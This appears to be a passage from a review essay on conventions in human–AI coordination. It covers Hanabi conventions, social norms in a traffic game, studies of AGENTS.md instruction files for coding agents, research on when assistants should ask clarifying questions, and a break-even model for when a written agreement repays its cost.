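The written conventions raised scores with Will-Hanabi by 5 to 11 points, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5.1 came close to the 21.05 points that the bot scores when playing with itself. The text also let programs carry out the finesse, which off-belief learning had not found. The models probably benefited from some knowledge of the conventions even in runs without the text, since they earned 83% to 89% of the points when asked to recall the conventions.

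With the human proxies, the same text made little difference. Two models gained about a point and two lost about a point. The proxies imitate players who combine conventions from several levels, so Level 1 may describe only part of what they do. They also take the whole history of a game into account, so their play may suffer less when a partner breaks a rule. Off-belief learning did well with the proxies and very badly with Will-Hanabi, so the choice of stand-in can reverse a ranking. Only games with live people could show which stand-in better predicts results with humans.

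The hybrid method combines a written convention with ordinary practice. A neural network learns by playing with itself, but it also pays a penalty when its moves differ from those of the language model's program:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hybrid}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.2.$$

A network trained the same way but without the penalty scored 24.48 in self-play, slightly more than the hybrids' 24.3, but only 11.64 with the human proxies and 4.41 with Will-Hanabi. With the penalty, and a program by GPT-6 Astra as the guide, those last two scores rose to 21.75 and 21.97. The two networks' conventions thus work almost equally well when both players use them, and nearly all the difference in scores with other partners comes from whether the partner uses them too.

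### Social norms tested with live people

None of these programs played with a live person. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did test explicit rules with live people, in a simple traffic game. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and their paths cross. Both start with 50 points and lose some whenever they change speed. The first to cross gains 50 points, but if they collide, the pedestrian loses 150 and the driver loses 100. Each player has a separate score, so this isn't a pure team problem, but both lose heavily if they fail to settle who goes first.

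The researchers derived three norms from 3,456 games between people. Players should make clear early who will go first. One player should claim priority while the other yields. Priority should usually go to the player with the advantage, such as the one who is closer or faster. The researchers turned these norms into instructions for language models.

They first tested five small models on recorded human movements, two seconds at a time. Without the norms, four of the five raised the estimated collision risk above the human level. The fifth, GPT-5.4 Mini, lowered it but gave way too often. With the norms, three models brought the risk below the human level and still went first as often as people did. But the recorded players couldn't respond to the model, so this was another test with stand-ins for live partners.

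The language models were too slow for live play, so Yang and colleagues trained small, fast networks to copy the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under four different prompts. Twenty-four people each played 72 trials with these networks. When the prompt included the norms, the combined score of person and machine was nearly four times the score with the basic prompt and 43% higher than the average for pairs of people. The people themselves earned more with this version than with any other.

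The comparison with two other prompts is more informative. The norms beat an instruction to work out the other player's intent before acting by 51%, but they beat an instruction to put avoiding collisions first by only 12%. The second instruction must therefore also have outscored human pairs, by about 28%, so a single instruction to avoid collisions was enough to get most of the improvement over the basic prompt.

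The third norm was especially useful when identical networks met, because it gave them different roles. When the machine played with people, only the machine received the rules. That could work because the rules came from what people already did. The participants believed they were playing with other people, and they might act differently towards a car they knew had no driver.

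## Written instructions for AI assistants, and when an agreement repays its cost

Many software projects already have a written agreement with AI assistants, in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md kept next to the code. A coding agent, which is a language model that edits files and runs programs, loads the file at the start of a session. A typical file contains the commands for building and testing the program, rules for formatting code, a map of the folders and a list of things the agent must not do. Such a file is a protocol because the developers chose among commands and formats that could all have worked, and wrote down their choices before the task began.

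Ana could keep a similar file for her travel assistant. It might contain three lines: "The Leeds train leaves from North", "I like window seats" and "After a cancellation, use North". The assistant could look up the first in a timetable and work out the second from her past bookings. If her train has never been cancelled, the third is recorded only in the file.

### Do instruction files help coding agents?

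In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents on two sets of tasks. The first was SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of 300 real problems from popular Python projects that had no instruction files. The second was a new set of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such files. The agents worked on both sets without a file and with one generated by a language model. On the new tasks, they also worked with the developers' own file.

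| Instruction file | Average change in success rate | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | +20% |
| Generated, new tasks | −2% | +23% |
| Developers' own, new tasks | +2.4% | up to +19% |

None of these changes in success was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The extra cost came from the agents running more tests, searching more and reading more when they had a file. Many of the files include an overview of the project's folders, but this didn't help the agents reach the relevant code sooner.

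The agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a Python package manager, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some of that difference must come from projects that don't use uv and so have no reason to mention it. But agents also used project-specific tools more often when they had the file than when the researchers withheld it.

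In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) varied how the agent received the instructions. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, worked on tasks from three Python projects. The agents had either no file, the whole file in the prompt, or a folder of notes to consult when needed. Each agent tried every task three times under each condition, which gave 288 scored runs.

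| What the agent had | Claude Code, 15 tasks | Codex, 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Notes to consult | 55.6% | 52.9% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. Khatri estimates that the true effect is below 10 percentage points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex, but the experiment was small. In Khatri's simulation, an experiment with 17 tasks would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks.

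Khatri also read the runs that had nearly succeeded and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. In one, the task was to renew a login before it expired, but the agent waited for the login to fail and then tried again. A missing instruction could also explain that failure, since an agent told to renew early could probably have done it. But the project's file didn't include that instruction, and giving the agents the file never turned a near miss into a success.

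A one-line warning in one file, that the project's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, did seem to change how an agent worked. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt. With the file it did so 2.4 times, and with the notes 1.7 times, and the average attempt took about 34 minutes instead of 45. The result is tentative, because Khatri noticed it only afterwards, on a handful of tasks. This kind of fact takes an agent a long time to learn by itself, because it has to run the tests to find out how slow they are.

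### What success tests leave out

Gloaguen and colleagues recommend writing only what an agent needs and the project's other documentation lacks. A reasonable reading of both studies is that a line in a file is useful to the extent that the agent could not have inferred it. A description of the folder layout, for example, uses tokens every time the agent reads it and replaces a search the agent already does well.

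Neither study tests that reading directly, and the design of the larger one makes a file's value hard to detect. Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model rewrite every new task as a precise description, averaging about 212 words, because some of the originals were nearly empty. Even without the file, an agent therefore had a clear description of what to build. They also wanted any correct solution to pass the tests, so they corrected by hand those that fitted only the original developers' solution. These tests fairly measure whether the code works, but code can break every convention in the file and still pass.

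Such a test can't detect whether an assistant follows an arbitrary preference. If Ana wants dates written as day and month, or her Friday afternoons left free, and a competent assistant does otherwise, a general test won't catch an error, but she still has to correct it. The value of written conventions is clearer when a partner acts on them. In Hanabi, they raised programs' scores by 5 to 11 points with a bot that followed the same conventions. Khatri leaves open whether a file written for a specific task, with a fact the agent provably can't infer, would raise success.

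The agents in both studies are no longer the strongest available. Better models will probably infer more from the code, which would make overviews even less useful, but they can't infer a choice that left no evidence.

### Files that fall out of date

A protocol works only while both sides use the same version. Different coding agents read different instruction files. For *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) collected 3,387 of these files from a sample of 1,000 projects. Among the more popular projects with any instruction file, 42% had files in at least two formats.

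Those files can come to contradict each other. The location-tracking program Dawarich has both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md. Under AGENTS.md, agents must check the formatting of JavaScript code with a tool called Prettier, but under CLAUDE.md they must use a different tool, Biome. Two agents could each follow their own file and keep reformatting each other's work.

Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections that covered the same topic in two files from one project. The guidance was the same in different words in 33% of pairs, different but compatible in 51%, and different enough to make agents behave differently in 16%. Some of the differences may be deliberate, because half of all the pairs applied to different parts of the project. Accidental differences are hard to spot because an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md in the same project typically cover nearly identical topics but share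 few headings. A developer who updates "Running tests" in one may not notice "Test commands" in the other.

Of the files with a traceable history, 40% had only one recorded change. They may still have been up to date, since their projects' habits may not have changed either. People editing the files added headings far more often than they removed them. For build and installation instructions, there were 959 additions and 239 deletions.

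The circumstances of updates varied with the file format. About 65% of changes to CLAUDE.md files accompanied a code change, which is when a convention is most likely to need revising. 48% of changes to GitHub Copilot's instruction files came within two weeks of an agent's contribution that had failed or needed heavy review. In those cases, people may have been fixing an agreement that had not worked.

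### Asking instead of guessing

An assistant that lacks an instruction can also ask for it. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* distinguishes gaps an agent can fill by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. Several recent experiments remove information from a task and measure how much of the lost performance an assistant can recover by asking questions.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent got an incomplete request for a piece of software and could question a simulated client, played by a language model that knew all the requirements. It then had to write the software without further help. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, removed details from reports of software bugs. One model asked a single round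 of questions, a simulated user answered them, and a second model, the same in every condition, tried to fix the bug. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed:

| Who asked | No questions | With questions | Everything supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, new software | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, new software | 5 | 39 | 71 |
| GPT-5, bug reports | 22.4 | 35.6 | 41.6 |
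| CLARITI, bug reports | 22.4 | 36.8 | 41.6 |

These gains are much larger than any in the instruction-file studies, probably because the information was really missing. Asking questions recovered between half and three quarters of what the agents lost. A complete written specification still did better than asking, by 26 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, because the agents stopped asking too soon. Across the nine models that Li and colleagues tested, the average conversation ended with only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements fully disclosed.

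More questions don't necessarily help. CLARITI, a small model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained to ask useful questions that users can answer, did as well as GPT-5 while asking 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. It asked more often for error messages, which the researchers had found to be the most useful kind of missing detail. When they trained it without the reward for answerable questions, its success rate fell to 24.4%. That is still slightly above the result with no questions at all, so the questions seem to have been nearly useless, although the researchers conclude that unanswerable questions do active harm.

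An assistant's success depends heavily on when it asks questions. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of tasks when it asked everything before writing any code, but only 26% when it could ask at any point, perhaps because it lost track of which of its earlier assumptions the client had since corrected.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of timing by giving agents the missing information at different points in a run. On one set of short tasks, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.40 if the agent never learned the goal. The chance was 0.78 if the agent learned the goal a tenth of the way through, 0.50 at three tenths and 0.39 at seven tenths. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly, but was of no use by the seven-tenths mark. Each figure is based on a small number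 of cases.

By default, the models in that study asked too late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Training can improve the decision to ask. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question in response to 86% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of all cases, vague and clear.

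Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted the reasons Claude Code stops work in ordinary use and hands control back to the user. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude classified the sessions itself, and the figures don't show whether the questions were worth asking.

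### What questions cost the person

The simulated clients in these experiments never got tired. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tried to put a number on the burden. Every question $q$ costs one unit of the user's attention, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable:

$$A = \sum_q \big[1 + e(q) + w(q)\big].$$

A question is avoidable if, for example, the user has already answered it or the agent could look it up. A language model scored both added penalties. To check the measure, two people compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. In 75% of their clear judgments, they found the conversation with the higher total penalty more tiring. The added penalty for avoidable questions accounted for nearly all of this agreement, and question length hardly mattered.

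Zhang and colleagues then limited how many questions eight models could ask in customer-service tasks with simulated users. Without a limit, the models asked 2.8 questions per conversation on average.

| Most questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

The questions beyond the third added only 1.8 points of task reward (out of 100) per unit of attention. A user who would give up about two points to avoid one unit is therefore better off with the limit. Prompting the models to ask sparingly reduced the attention users had to give by only 16%. When a model also checked each question against a record of the user's earlier answers, the attention required fell by another 13% at the same limit.

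Models differed widely in how well they asked questions. In the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and scored 5.5 points higher than it did without asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. Asking too few useful questions can be a bigger problem than asking too many. In a shopping task, models with no limit on questions still discovered only 31% of what the shopper wanted.

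### A break-even rule

Written agreements, inference and questions all have costs, and a simple calculation shows when an agreement is worth making. Suppose Ana and her assistant will use a convention $T$ times. Each time, they both apply the same version with probability $s$, which is below 1 because she may forget it, the file may be out of date, or the two may read it differently. If they match, the payoff is $V_c$, and if they clash it is $V_m$. Without the convention, inference or some safe fallback gives $V_s$. If the agreement costs $C$ to set up, it is worth making when

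$$T\big[sV_c + (1-s)V_m - V_s\big] > C.$$

No number of uses can repay the cost unless the expression in brackets is positive, which requires

$$s > \frac{V_s - V_m}{V_c - V_m}.$$

This model is illustrative, and the numbers below are chosen for convenience. No experiment above measured all of these quantities together.

Take payoffs of 10 for a match, −10 for a clash and 5 for the fallback, as in Cat and Dog. The threshold is $15/20 = 0.75$. At $s = 0.95$, the convention gives $9.5 - 0.5 = 9$ on average, a gain of 4 per use over the fallback, so a set-up cost of 20 needs more than five uses. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

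| Assumption | $s$ must exceed | Gain per use at $s = 0.95$ | Uses needed to more than repay 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.75 | 4 | 6 |
| A clash gives 0 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5 |
| A clash gives −100 | 0.955 | −0.5 | never |
| All payoffs ten times larger | 0.75 | 40 | 1 |
| Inference gives 8 | 0.90 | 1 | 21 |

Higher stakes can therefore make an agreement more or less worthwhile. If everything about the task matters ten times as much, a single use justifies the effort of making the agreement. But if only a clash becomes worse, a convention that works 95% of the time is worse than having none. Better inference also makes an agreement harder to justify. In the suitcase problem, always using North was worth 1.5 when both remembered it, while the assistant that watched the tram stop earned 1.7 without any agreement, so agreeing to use North would not have been worth even a little effort.

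The rule applies to each line of an instruction file separately. The developers' files in Gloaguen and colleagues' tasks averaged 641 words, and a line about a rare situation may never be used. Every line also lowers the payoff of each use, because the agent reads the whole file each time. If a line lowers the payoff by $m$ per use, the threshold rises to $(V_s + m - V_m)/(V_c - V_m)$, so with the original payoffs and $m = 1$, $s$ must exceed 0.8.

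A convention that nobody maintains can stop being worth using. Suppose $s$ starts at 0.95 and falls by 2% after every use because nobody updates the file as habits change. With the original payoffs, $s$ falls below the threshold after twelve uses. By then the convention has gained about 24.5, barely more than the set-up cost, whereas a well-maintained one would have gained 48.

Writing instructions for an AI assistant takes mental effort and can be frustrating, as well as taking time. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people described what they wanted from a social media feed either in a structured form or in an interview with a language model. The interview took longer but required about as much mental effort and was less frustrating. Some people using the form had trouble working out what to write.

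### Adding the option of asking

If Ana can be reached, the assistant can ask her instead of relying on the convention. Let $k$ be the full cost of a question, and suppose her answer always leads to the right action. Asking is then worth $V_c - k$. Putting this in place of $V_s$, the convention's advantage per use over asking every time is

$$k - (1-s)(V_c - V_m).$$

Following a convention avoids the need to ask a question but risks a clash. With the original payoffs and $k = 1$, following the convention and asking do equally well at $s = 0.95$, so even a convention that beats the fallback gains nothing over asking. At $s = 0.99$, the convention gains 0.8 per use and needs more than 25 uses to offset the initial 20. An assistant without a convention can use the same comparison to decide whether to ask or guess. If it is 90% sure what Ana wants, guessing loses 2 on average compared with knowing,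 while asking loses only 1, so it should ask. If it is 99% sure, guessing loses only 0.2 on average, so it should go ahead.

Answers don't always lead to the right action. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the agents incorrectly described 3% to 6% of the requirements that simulated clients had fully disclosed. If Ana's answer leads to the right action 95% of the time, asking is worth 8 rather than 9, and a convention with $s = 0.95$ again gains 1 per use.

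What does a question cost? Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, separate the interruption, the time it takes to answer, and the delay. In their model, the person is free in each period with probability $a$, so an agent with nothing else to do waits $1/a$ periods on average. If the interruption costs 0.2, answering costs 0.3, each period of delay costs 0.1 and Ana is free one period in five, then

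$$k = 0.2 + 0.3 + \frac{0.1}{0.2} = 1.$$

If the assistant has other work to do while it waits, most of the delay may do no harm, and $k$ falls towards 0.5. Wang and colleagues show that an agent in this position can do better by asking earlier. If Ana's phone has no signal, the assistant could wait indefinitely, and this is when she most needs a convention.

The assistant can also search her records before asking. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they contain the answer, and that each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search succeeds with probability 0.3. After two failures, the third succeeds with probability 0.14, because the answer is probably not there. When several agents share one person, each question delays the others, so no rule based on each agent separately gives the best order for answering the questions.

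An assistant can combine asking and agreeing by asking Ana once and saving her answer. This adds a line to the protocol with about the effort of asking one question, and only for a situation that has come up. With the original payoffs and $s = 0.95$, the line makes up for that effort the next time she needs it. She should check what the assistant saved, since "use North" and "use the station with the earliest train" might both fit her answer.

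Ana can only estimate $s$ from experience. If a convention matched only 75% of the time, eleven matches in a row would have a probability of about 4%, so after eleven she can be fairly confident that the convention exceeds that threshold. When a clash gives −100 and the threshold is 0.955, she would need about 65 matches in a row for similar confidence. Few people will use one convention that often without a change in circumstances, so when a clash would be that bad, the assistant should confirm with her before it acts.
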